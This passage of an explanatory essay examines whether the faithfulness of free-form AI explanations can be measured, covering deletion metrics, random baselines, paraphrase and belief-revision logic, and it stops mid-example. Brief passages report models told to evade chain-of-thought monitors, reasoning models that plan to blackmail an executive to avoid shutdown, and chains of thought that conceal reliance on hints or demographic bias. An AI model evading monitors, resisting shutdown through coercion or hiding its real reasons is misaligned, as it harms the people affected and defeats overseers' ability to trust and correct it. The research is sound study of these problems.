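# Can the faithfulness of free-form explanations be measured? Deletion, paraphrase and the search for a general metric

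## What faithfulness is and how deleting words measures it

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes what produced a model's answer. The term is used in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems' decisions understandable to people. Much of the recent work on faithfulness concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, sort documents and write prose. For example, a bank might use a language model to screen loan applications. The model turns an applicant down and adds the sentence "the income is too low for a loan of this size". A reader can't tell from the wording alone whether this sentence describes what led to the refusal or gives a respectable reason that had no part in it.

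The difference matters legally in the United States, where creditors who refuse a loan must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret both the regulation and the purpose of the legislation behind it as requiring that the stated reasons reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

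Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a design that tends to produce plausible explanations without ensuring that they are faithful. One component makes a decision, and a second, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text about it. The second component learns what people tend to say about such decisions, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the first component did. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with such an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning.

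An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the model relied on.

### The forms an explanation can take

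The form of an explanation determines which tests are available. A highlight marks part of the input text, called the rationale span, as the reason for the answer. In a loan application, the span might be "earns 18,000 a year". A free-form explanation is unrestricted prose and may use words and facts that aren't in the input.

Free-form explanations also differ in when the model writes them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses this as an order of generation. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the answer and $z$ the explanation, and read $p(y \mid x)$ as the probability of the answer given the input. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer:

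$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$$

A chain of thought, written $r$ here, is reasoning text that comes before it:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, r)$$

The answer $y$ is not conditioned on the post-hoc explanation $z$, so changing $z$ could not have altered the answer. It is conditioned on the chain of thought, which the model can therefore use, but the formula does not specify whether it does. Some systems learn to produce the answer and explanation together, which can make the two agree more often, but this agreement does not show that they share a cause.

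Faithfulness is a pressing concern because developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, though this finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

### Why every measure is a proxy

Nobody can measure the faithfulness of a language model's explanation directly, by comparing the explanation with the process it describes. The process is a very long series of arithmetic operations, and there is no agreed way to translate those operations into reasons. Sun concludes that every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and that results can vary with the task and the model.

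Human judges can assess whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. For the same reason, nobody can collect explanations reliably labelled "faithful" or "unfaithful" and train a grader on them. Correct answers to the task don't help either, because wrong answers also have causes, and a measure based on the correct answer rewards explanations of what the model should have done.

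The remaining option is to test for something observable that should accompany a faithful explanation. Any such test needs an assumption that connects what we observe to faithfulness, which is hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use and found that they rest on three assumptions.

The model assumption holds that two models give the same answers if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical behaviour must be unfaithful. Researchers have used this to discredit highlights by training one model to copy another's predictions while producing different highlights. The assumption also supports checking whether an explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, makes the same decisions as the model it explains. Taken literally, the assumption is surely too strong, since two sorting programs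 can return the same list by different procedures.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So if a model refuses two nearly identical applications, it should give nearly the same explanation for both. A single pair with substantially different explanations is enough to refute faithfulness, while confirming it would require searching a vast number of pairs.

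Deletion tests rest mainly on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it.

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a more recent position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that none of the three assumptions holds for large language models. It cites nondeterminism against the model assumption, since the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. It cites prompt sensitivity against the prediction assumption, since removing a comma can change the answer, so a model may treat two inputs differently even when a person would consider them similar. It cites stored knowledge against the linearity assumption, since a model may ignore the input text and answer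 from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed from a review.

Some of these objections are more serious for deletion than others. Random sampling is one source of nondeterminism, but it matters little if the tester reads the model's probabilities or averages over many runs. Stored knowledge seems to be more of a problem for the explanation than for the test, as Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede. If an explanation attributes the answer to certain words, and the answer stays the same when the tester deletes those words, the explanation was wrong about the basis of the decision. Sensitivity to the prompt is harder to dismiss. If a missing comma can change the answer, the fall in confidence after a deletion may have little to do with which words the tester deleted. The assumption of independence is also doubtful,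 as the loan example below will show.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued for graded scores because they thought strict faithfulness unattainable. They reasoned that an explanation is an approximation and loses information about the process, so by the pigeonhole principle the two will differ for some inputs. Researchers can find such inputs if they search long enough, and by 2020 much of the literature consisted of doing so. Every method therefore fails a yes-or-no standard, which makes the standard useless for choosing between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for degrees of faithfulness, either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, so that someone could judge whether a method was faithful enough for a purpose. They left the formal definition to others.

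### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The graded scores that became standard for highlights come from the benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). It combines seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. The tasks range from judging film reviews to checking factual claims and reading reports of clinical trials. Two of the datasets, the commonsense question set CoS-E and the inference set e-SNLI, also contain explanations that people wrote in free text. *ERASER* left these out because its subject was extracted spans, so the most widely used measure of faithfulness never covered free-text explanations.

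Both of its faithfulness scores work by erasure. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on input $x$, let $r$ be the rationale span, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without that span. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the tester deletes the span:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the span:

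$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on those words, and low sufficiency, because they were nearly enough to produce it on their own. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a lower score means a more sufficient span. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction after the highlighted words were deleted.

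In the loan application example, with invented numbers, the model refuses with probability 0.90, and the highlight is "earns 18,000 a year". Without those words, the probability of refusal is 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Given only those words, the model refuses with probability 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The highlight looks good on both scores.

Length needs control, however. A highlight that covers the whole application has a sufficiency of exactly zero, the ideal value, and its comprehensiveness is the difference between the full text and an empty page. Nobody learns anything from it. Many highlighting methods assign each token (a word or fragment of a word) an importance score, and for these DeYoung and colleagues cut the list at the average length of the human highlights in the dataset. They also defined a version that does not depend on a single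 cut. It deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the falls:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \big[\, m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k) \,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of cuts and $r_k$ contains the tokens up to cut $k$. The benchmark did not apply these scores to models built to answer from a selected span alone, which its creators regarded as faithful by construction. They offered the two scores as a starting point for other models and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

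The two scores can disagree about which highlight is better. Suppose the same application also mentions two missed payments, and a second highlight marks only those words. Deleting them leaves the probability of refusal at 0.85, because the low income is still there. Keeping only them gives 0.88, because the steady job that counted against refusal is gone. The income highlight is far better on comprehensiveness (0.55 against 0.05), but the missed-payments highlight scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.02 against 0.10).

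Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals occur between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and between each of them and a third measure that grades numerical importance scores. They attribute the reversals to a shared but incompletely specified requirement, that an explanation "accurately represents the model's behaviour". Each score completes this requirement with a different claim about the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness tests whether the answer depended on them, and sufficiency tests whether they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues think the choice between the two must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. For an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, dependence seems more relevant, though sufficiency might matter more to an auditor looking for a forbidden ground of refusal.

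The linearity assumption also fails for the missed payments, because their effect depends on what else is in the application. They have no single contribution that a deletion could measure. Deletion is even less reliable when the application repeats information. If an attached payslip gave the same salary, deleting "earns 18,000 a year" might change nothing, and comprehensiveness would then be close to zero even for a model that decided on income alone.

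### What a deletion does to the model

Deleting a span removes evidence, but it also leaves a text unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when deleting words changes a particular trained model's prediction, the deletion is unambiguously the cause. A model for which the shortened text was not unusual would be a different model. They therefore find the usual objection to deletion tests too weak. That objection, which they trace to Sara Hooker and colleagues, is that a fall in performance might come from the lost information or from the unusual input, and the tester cannot tell which.

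Their own objection is that readers expect a highlight to reflect what the model has learned from data to treat as evidence. On strange inputs, the prediction also depends on the random numbers training started from and the settings the designer chose, because no data ever corrected the model there. In their extreme case, someone trains BERT, an early language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, and then tests highlights by replacing the word with the special mask token. Every test compares the prediction for a word with the prediction for a lone mask. The mask never occurred in the sentiment training, so the second prediction is close to arbitrary.

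Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a word: cutting it out of the sequence, replacing it with the mask token, replacing its numerical representation with zeros, blocking the model's attention to it, and averaging over words that another model proposes for the gap. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method and measured the classifier's accuracy. On film-review sentences, using zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. For RoBERTa, a related model, cutting words out lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Since the missing words were the same, these differences come from how they were removed.

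Their remedy is to train the model on shortened inputs as well. They added to each batch a second copy of every example, with most of its tokens removed at random and its label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped by only 0.7 points on average, while robustness to removal rose by as much as 22.9 points. After this training, the best comprehensiveness scores that a random search over highlights could find were lower on all five datasets in the main comparison, by up to 24 points. Sufficiency on SNLI, the inference dataset behind e-SNLI, went from about −1.5 to 15.4 points. The negative score means that, before the extra training, a random search could find fragments that left the model slightly more confident than the full text did. A good share of the earlier scores apparently came from how easily odd fragments make a model confident when it hasn't been trained on such inputs.

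Retraining produces a different model from the one somebody wanted to explain. A bank's customer, for example, cares about the model the bank actually runs. Retraining is also of little use to an outsider who can only send text to a commercial system.

### Comparing with random deletions

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and estimate how much an arbitrary deletion lowers the probability of its prediction. In the loan example, suppose the tester deletes many random spans, each as long as "earns 18,000 a year", and the probability of refusal is then 0.60 on average. An arbitrary deletion therefore lowers the probability by 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Of the comprehensiveness of 0.55, only 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 is specific to the highlighted words. More than half of the apparent evidence of faithfulness would also have appeared, on average, for a random highlight.

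The ERASER results already contained a comparison of this kind. On e-SNLI, highlights from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the answers on altered inputs, had an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.437. Highlights from the model's attention weights had 0.105, barely above the 0.081 for random importance scores. The benchmark did not include a statistical test of the difference.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, supply one. Their framework, whose name stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, keeps the top 20% of tokens according to a highlighting method, removes or replaces the rest, and asks how much of the prediction survives. With $s(x)$ for the model's score on the full input, $s(x_o^r)$ for its score after the intervention $o$ on everything outside the highlight, and $s(\emptyset)$ for its score on an empty input, they define

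$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_o^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Normalised score retention (NSR) is 1 when the highlight preserves the whole prediction and 0 when it does no better than an empty input. Unlike plain sufficiency, it accounts for the probability the model would give with no input. If the bank's model refused even an empty application with probability 0.70, the 0.80 for "earns 18,000 a year" would give an NSR of only (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70), or one half.

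The framework then repeats the computation for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The highlight's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats. In the paper's example, a model gives the positive label a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", against 0.50 for empty input. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" yields 0.72, an NSR of 0.79, and the highlight beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. Basu and Chakraborty call this strong faithfulness. Their formula for the significance of a single result gives (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), about 0.098, which is above the customary 0.05 threshold, so the evidence has to come from averaging over many examples.

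Besides deletion, they also used retrieval infill, which fills the gaps with tokens from other examples and excludes tokens that hint at a label. The film example's win rate fell from 92% under deletion to 68% under infill. The main experiments tested seven models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using highlights from attention and from gradients (a measure of how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each token). The two interventions differed most for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention highlights won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion and 42.6% under infill. In 5 of the 28 pairings of model and task, switching the intervention moved attention's win rate across 55%, the threshold they treat as positive evidence.

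Under deletion, 18 of 56 configurations had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty describe these highlights as worse than random, which is a little strong for most of them, since many of the win rates are between 45% and 50% and only two are below 40%. Fourteen of the eighteen are gradient highlights, which in the cases the authors inspected had picked out function words such as "a" and missed the adjectives. Although a human reader would have noticed this at once, agreement with human readers did not generally predict the win rate. On e-SNLI, the overlap between a highlight and the words people had marked had practically no correlation with the win rate, below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models.

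To see how much the random baseline changes verdicts, Basu and Chakraborty ran both frameworks on 120 configurations: ten large commercial and open models, six reasoning tasks and two metrics. They deleted steps in a chain of thought rather than words of the input. The two frameworks disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of the configurations, and ERASER gave the more favourable score in 92% of those disagreements. Llama-70B on a commonsense task is typical. Removing steps damaged the answer badly whichever steps they were, so its raw comprehensiveness was 0.95, close to the maximum, but its win rate against random deletions was 19%.

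The exact percentages deserve some caution. They depend on the authors' own cut-offs, which count a raw score above 0.5 and a win rate above 55% as positive. Some of the disagreements they list also concern sufficiency, although the text mentions only comprehensiveness. The direction of the bias is easier to believe than its size, because it follows from the arithmetic of the loan example. If any deletion lowers confidence, a score without a baseline attributes the whole drop to the highlighted words.

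A win rate measures how often the highlight beats a random choice but not by how much, so a highlight that always wins by a tiny margin still scores 100%. The difference of 0.25 in the loan example does measure the margin, but it doesn't account for how much the random deletions varied. A careful tester would want both measures, calculated with more than one method of removing words.

### What makes a span deletable

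All of these corrections keep the basic operation, which is called an erasure operator. It is a fixed rule that takes a text and a part to remove, and returns the text without that part. Critics dispute which rule is best and how to read the result, but they agree that the operation exists. For highlights, it exists because of three properties that are easy to overlook.

A highlight is part of the input. The words "earns 18,000 a year" are in the application that the model read before refusing it, so deleting them changes something that could have affected the decision.

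The span's boundaries are also known, so a program can find its first and last tokens without interpreting anything, and two testers who disagree about what the words mean will still delete the same ones. A random baseline depends on known boundaries too, because the tester must draw other spans of equal length.

Finally, once the tester has fixed the rule, removing the span from the application leaves one particular text, which the model can read and answer again. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, judges metrics of this family unsuitable for explanations in natural language, and Sun explains that such explanations cannot be directly removed from the input. For example, the sentence "the income is too low for a loan of this size" occurs nowhere in the application, and the bank's model could have made the same claim in quite different words.

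## What removing a claim from prose could mean

A claim is one thing that an explanation asserts, in whatever words, such as "the income is too low for a loan of this size". Testing a claim by deletion would require an erasure operator that works on claims instead of spans of text. The argument below for why such an operator is hard to build combines points that researchers have made separately.

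1. A removal test for a claim needs a rule that finds the claim in a text and takes it out.
2. The rule can find the claim by its wording or by its meaning.
3. A rule that goes by wording catches some phrasings of the claim and misses others, so two explanations with the same meaning can get different scores.
4. A rule that goes by meaning needs a judge of when two passages mean the same, and a different judge can produce a different score.
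5. So a removal test for unrestricted prose either depends on its judge or violates paraphrase invariance, the requirement that two explanations with the same meaning get the same score.

Suppose the bank's model writes its reasons before it decides, so that a tester can edit the reasons and let the model decide again. Here are two wordings of them:

- "The income is too low for a loan of this size. The applicant has also missed two payments."
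- "The applicant doesn't earn enough to borrow this much. The applicant has also missed two payments."

The model refuses with probability 0.90 after either text (the numbers are again invented). The tester's rule deletes every sentence that contains the word "income". In the "income" version, it deletes the opening sentence, the probability of refusal falls to 0.55, and the claim scores 0.35. In the "earn" version, it deletes nothing, and the same claim scores zero. Adding "earn" to the rule fixes this case, but the rule would still miss "the repayments would swallow most of her salary".

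The tester might instead ask a judge whether the two opening sentences make the same claim. Judges could reasonably disagree. If the judge says yes, both texts score 0.35. A stricter judge might say no, because a pension is income but not earnings, and the "earn" version would score zero again.

### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1 concerns only removal, so the argument does not apply to a metric that removes nothing, such as one that measures whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to other inputs. Premise 2 also covers deletion by position, such as deleting the second sentence of every explanation. A claim has no fixed position in prose, so this method has the same fault as deletion by wording: it treats two orderings of the same reasons differently.

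Only experiments can show how often a rule based on wording goes wrong. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) checked whether explanations mentioned certain words. They defined a mention by meaning, but their program compared words, and they left an automatic check of meaning to future work. One author then read 800 of the explanations and found no paraphrases, so comparing words apparently did no harm in that experiment. But the models were versions of T5-base, a small language model that the team had trained on three collections of explanations. In one of these, e-SNLI, templates such as "X is the same as Y" cover 97.4% of the training explanations, and a model that has learned to fill in templates has little reason to paraphrase.

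Chains of thought are less regular. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledged a hint. It used 10,276 chains from 12 open-weight models, in which a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had changed the model's answer. One method, a set of 38 text patterns, found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the chains. Another, which added a panel of three language models to judge the chains the patterns had missed, found one in 82.6%. For one model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.4%. The size of the overall gap is uncertain, because Young's pattern rates for each kind of hint average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%.

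Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that judged all the chains independently, found acknowledgements in only 69.7%. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the combined patterns and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young attributes the disagreement to two different standards, mentioning the hint and actually relying on it. Much of the disagreement is therefore between pattern matching and Sonnet's judgement of meaning, because any chain that matched a pattern counted as an acknowledgement without further judgement.

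A cleaner comparison uses only the chains that no pattern matched and that the panel rejected. According to the companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), Sonnet got the same prompt as the panel, which asked whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. By Young's counts, Sonnet accepted 722 of the 1,791 chains in this group, or 40%. Some of these reversals may have occurred because the panel read at most 4,000 characters of each chain. Judges might also agree more often about paraphrase, since it is easier to judge whether two texts mean the same thing than whether a chain relies on a hint. Still, Sonnet and the panel disagreed on hundreds of chains, and nobody had labelled the chains by hand to show which was right.

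One reply to premise 4 is that a frozen language model is a fixed judge. If all testers use the same model with the same settings, they will get the same score. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this approach. It uses a frozen embedding model to decide whether two sentences of a chain of thought have the same content. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and the similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A pair with a similarity below the median counts as different.

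Using the same judge every time makes the scores reproducible, but it doesn't make them paraphrase-invariant. Suppose three sentences are represented by vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°, and the judge counts two sentences as the same claim when their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. Neighbouring sentences count as the same claim because cos 30° ≈ 0.87, but the outer two count as different because cos 60° = 0.50. Deleting everything that matches the sentence at 0° leaves the sentence at 60° in place, while deleting everything that matches the sentence at 30° removes all three. The result therefore depends on which sentence the tester wrote down, even though the judge counts those at 0° and 30° as the same claim. A judge that sorted every sentence into one fixed class of meaning would avoid this, but someone would have to define the classes for unrestricted prose, and different people would define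 them differently.

### Three things that removal can mean

Suppose the judges agree on what the claim is. A tester who sets out to remove "the income is too low" could still do any of these:

- take the fact out of the input, by deleting "earns 18,000 a year" from the application
- take the statement out of the explanation, by deleting the sentence about income from the model's reasons
- stop the model from using the information, wherever it comes from

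Different ways of removing a claim can give different results. For the model that decides on income alone, deleting the salary from the application doesn't change the answer, because the model can still read the income on the payslip. Deleting the sentence from the model's reasons doesn't change it either, because the model can read the application again. The answer would change only if the model could no longer use the income at all, and only that change would show that the explanation was faithful. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports the general problem that deleting from the input cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundancy in the data.

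A statement that a tester takes out of a chain of thought may also come back. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes how the surrounding context can lead the model to replace a deleted sentence with another of the same meaning. Macar and colleagues found that the idea may also return several sentences later. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of times they had to intervene before its content stayed absent. They then measure the sentence's importance only on continuations in which the content never returned:

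$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the sentence, the $T_j$ are the sentences of the new continuation, and $\not\approx$ means that the embedding model classifies two sentences as different. $A_{S_i}$ is the model's final decision with the sentence present, $A'_{S_i}$ is its final decision without the sentence's content, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ.

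How thoroughly the content was removed affected the findings. Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models a scenario in which they could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When the deleted content could return, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. When it stayed absent, sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more than the others, and sentences about self-preservation made almost no difference (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003).

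Even this kind of removal changes only the text. Sun notes that editing a chain of thought may leave the information in the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. A model might also infer a low income from "works part-time as a cleaner". To block every way the model could still use the information, a tester has to intervene inside the model, for example by erasing a concept from its activations, and decide what counts as information about income.

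### A deleted claim can follow from the rest

Logicians who study belief revision call the removal of a claim "contraction". Their dominant model, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), contracting a set of sentences by a claim should leave a smaller set that no longer implies the claim, without giving up anything unnecessarily.

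Take an explanation of three sentences:

- $p$: The income is below 20,000.
- $p \rightarrow q$: If the income is below 20,000, it is too low for this loan.
- $q$: The income is too low for this loan.

Deleting $q$ achieves nothing, because the other two sentences imply it. One of them has to go as well, and the theory lists the largest subsets that don't imply $q$, known as remainders:

$$\{p,\ p \rightarrow q,\ q\} \bot q = \{\{p\},\ \{p \rightarrow q\}\}$$

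A selection function $\gamma$ then picks one or more remainders, and the contraction keeps what the chosen ones have in common:

$$A \div q = \bigcap \gamma(A \bot q)$$

Deleting the claim could leave the fact about the income, the rule about loans, or nothing at all, and the three sentences do not determine which. The selection function needs a ranking of which beliefs are most worth keeping, which comes from outside the text. The problem is worse for the bank's model because it also reads the application. If the explanation keeps the rule, the model can look up the salary there and derive the deleted claim again.

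AGM contains a version of paraphrase invariance, a postulate called Extensionality. If two claims are logically equivalent, contracting by either gives the same result. But the postulate concerns the wording of the claim to be removed, not the wording of the text that contains it. The standard AGM model works with belief sets, which contain everything that follows from the beliefs in them. A real explanation is more like a belief base, which contains only the beliefs held in their own right, so it matters which beliefs are basic and which follow from others. The Encyclopedia compares the bases $\{p, q\}$ and $\{p, p \leftrightarrow q\}$, which have the same consequences but behave differently under change.

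In loan terms, let $p$ be "the income is too low" and $q$ be "the application fails the affordability check". One explanation asserts $p$ and $q$. Another asserts $p$ and that $q$ is true if and only if $p$ is. The two explanations are logically equivalent, but after $p is removed from each, only the first still implies that the application fails. If the tester works with everything the explanations imply, they become the same belief set, but the tester then needs a selection function to determine what to remove. I think this is a stronger result than the paraphrase argument, because it holds even if the tester can judge perfectly whether two explanations mean the same thing.

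Putting a removed claim back may not restore the original text, so a tester can't rely on this to check the removal. Under AGM's Recovery postulate it would, but that is the most disputed of the AGM postulates. In one of the Encyclopedia's counterexamples, a reader believes from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When she learns that the book is a novel, she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. If a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, she has no reason to believe again in the son or the daughter.

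Philosophers have asked a related question about meaning, which they call logical subtraction. It goes back to Wittgenstein, who asked what is left if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. Yablo's *Semantic Arithmetic* starts from the obvious definition, that $A - B$ is the statement $R$ such that $R$ and $B$ together are equivalent to $A$. Robert Jaeger had objected in 1973 that, unlike in arithmetic, there isn't exactly one such $R$. The objection holds even in an easy case. Subtracting "snow is cold" from "snow is cold and white" should leave "snow is white", but "snow is white if it is cold" also satisfies the definition.

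Some of Yablo's examples of subtraction, which he partly takes from André Fuhrmann, make sense, such as the remark that a gratin is a quiche not baked in a shell. But subtracting "it is coloured" from "it is red" seems to leave no sensible remainder. Yablo proposes that a remainder must be free of the subtracted claim $B$, meaning that whatever makes the remainder false, if it is false, must be compatible with $B$ being true, and whatever makes it true must be compatible with $B$ being false. He notes that the remainder may then depend on which statements are actually true. In that case, a program that sees only the explanation could not compute it.

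*The Limits of Subtraction* (2017), a reply to Yablo's later work, argues that subtracting one claim from another sometimes leaves nothing interesting. This happens in explanations whenever a word both describes and evaluates. If the bank's model writes "the applicant squandered her savings" and the tester subtracts "she spent her savings", it is hard to say what claim remains.

### What to put in the claim's place

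The tester also has to choose between leaving a gap, asserting the opposite and supplying another value. Yablo distinguishes the first two. Cancelling a claim removes the requirement that it be true and leaves the matter open, whereas negating it asserts that it is false. If the rest of the text implies the claim, adding the negation produces a contradiction, so even a tester who wants to assert the opposite must cancel the claim first.

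The method of removing a claim can determine the score. Suppose the bank's model refuses the original application, which gives a salary of 18,000, with probability 0.90. If the application omits income, the probability rises to 0.95 because a missing salary looks suspicious, so the fall is −0.05. If the application says instead that the income is sufficient, the probability is 0.20, a fall of 0.70. If it gives a salary of 19,000, the probability is 0.88, a fall of 0.02.

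Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, formalize the choice among alternative values. One of their standards counts part of an input as a reason if every alternative value would change the decision, while a weaker one requires only one such value. In their example, a classifier suggests where to take a friend. If the friend likes reading, it picks the cinema on a freezing or mild day and the beach on a hot one. On a freezing day, "because it is freezing" meets the weaker standard but not the stricter one, since the classifier would also pick the cinema in mild weather. They also prove that no method can meet the stricter standard while also always supplying an explanation and drawing it only from the features of the input.

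Their inputs are lists of features, each with a fixed set of possible values, so "every alternative" has a definite meaning. A claim in prose has no such list. "The income is too low" suggests a comparison with incomes that would have been high enough, while "the income is 18,000" suggests a comparison with any other figure, although both may describe the same fact about the same decision.

### When either of two reasons would be enough

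Removing one claim at a time can miss every cause. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with an income below 20,000 and anyone with two missed payments, and one applicant has both. The model would still refuse this applicant if only one of the two facts were removed, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Neither fact is then a cause under the but-for test, which counts a fact as a cause only if the refusal would not have happened without it. Yet an explanation that gave both reasons would be faithful.

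Preemption causes a similar failure. Suppose the model checks the income first and looks at the payments only if the income passes. The low income alone caused the refusal, but if the tester raises it, the model checks the payments and refuses anyway. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) analyses the same pattern in networks of arguments that attack and defend one another. Its remedy comes from the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causality, which lets a tester change several things at once and hold others, called witnesses, as they actually were. In the loan case, the tester raises the income while keeping the payments check switched off, as it was in the actual decision. The model then approves, so the income counts as a cause. For the overdetermined refusal, the tester changes both facts together.

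This requires many tests, since an explanation with ten claims has $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ sets of claims to change, even before the tester chooses witnesses. Changing a large enough set will often change the answer, so the tester must also look for the smallest sets that do. A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues start from networks in which every argument and every attack is explicit. A language model has no such explicit network, so a tester who wants to keep the payments check switched off must first find it.

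### Splitting a paragraph into claims

All this assumes that the tester has a list of the claims in an explanation. Atanasova and colleagues needed to extract the stated reasons automatically so they could turn them into a new input for the model. For e-SNLI, they relied on the templates and kept only parts that were sentences with a subject and a verb. They could build a new input for at most 4,487 of the 10,000 test examples. They could not construct an extractor for the commonsense questions in CoS-E.

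Removing a claim is hard to define partly because the size of a claim is arbitrary. "The income of 18,000 is too low for this loan" could be one claim or two: that the income is 18,000 and that this is too low. Suppose a metric deletes each claim in turn and averages the falls in the model's confidence. Deleting the whole sentence might lower confidence by 0.35, while deleting either half might lower it by only 0.05, because the model can reconstruct the missing half from the other. Splitting the sentence would then reduce the average from 0.35 to 0.05, although neither the explanation nor the model has changed.

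Belief bases show exactly the same effect. If an explanation states "the income is too low" and "the applicant has missed two payments" separately, contraction by the income claim leaves the missed payments. If it joins them with "and" in a single sentence, contraction removes the whole sentence, including the missed payments. A tester could split sentences at every "and", but "because" is harder. In "the income is too low because the applicant works part-time", removing only the link leaves both facts but no explanation. Pronouns also cause problems. If the next sentence begins "this is also why", deleting the sentence before it changes what "this" refers to.

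### Claims with nothing to delete

Some claims in an explanation have no counterpart in the input. The bank's model might write that lenders usually want repayments to stay below a third of income, although the application doesn't mention this. If the rule influenced the decision, the model learned it in training, and deleting the statement from the explanation doesn't remove the rule from the model's parameters.

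"I did not consider gender" asserts an absence. If it is true, no deletion should reveal an effect, so a removal score of zero would count in its favour. Testing it means varying the applicant's gender and looking for a difference in the decision, but even a clear difference can be hard to interpret. Macar and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using identical résumés with names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. They note that chains of thought virtually never mention such biases. In a regression, however, an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and White men's names was mediated by which sentences appeared in the chain, such as sentences calling the candidate overqualified. The relation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. A model could thus write "I did not consider gender"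 above a list of reasons that never mention gender, even though gender influenced which reasons it listed.

A claim such as "I weighed the steady job against the missed payments" describes a process. Suppose one model adds 1 point for a steady job, subtracts 2 for missed payments, and refuses when the total is below zero. Another refuses whenever there are missed payments and never uses the job.

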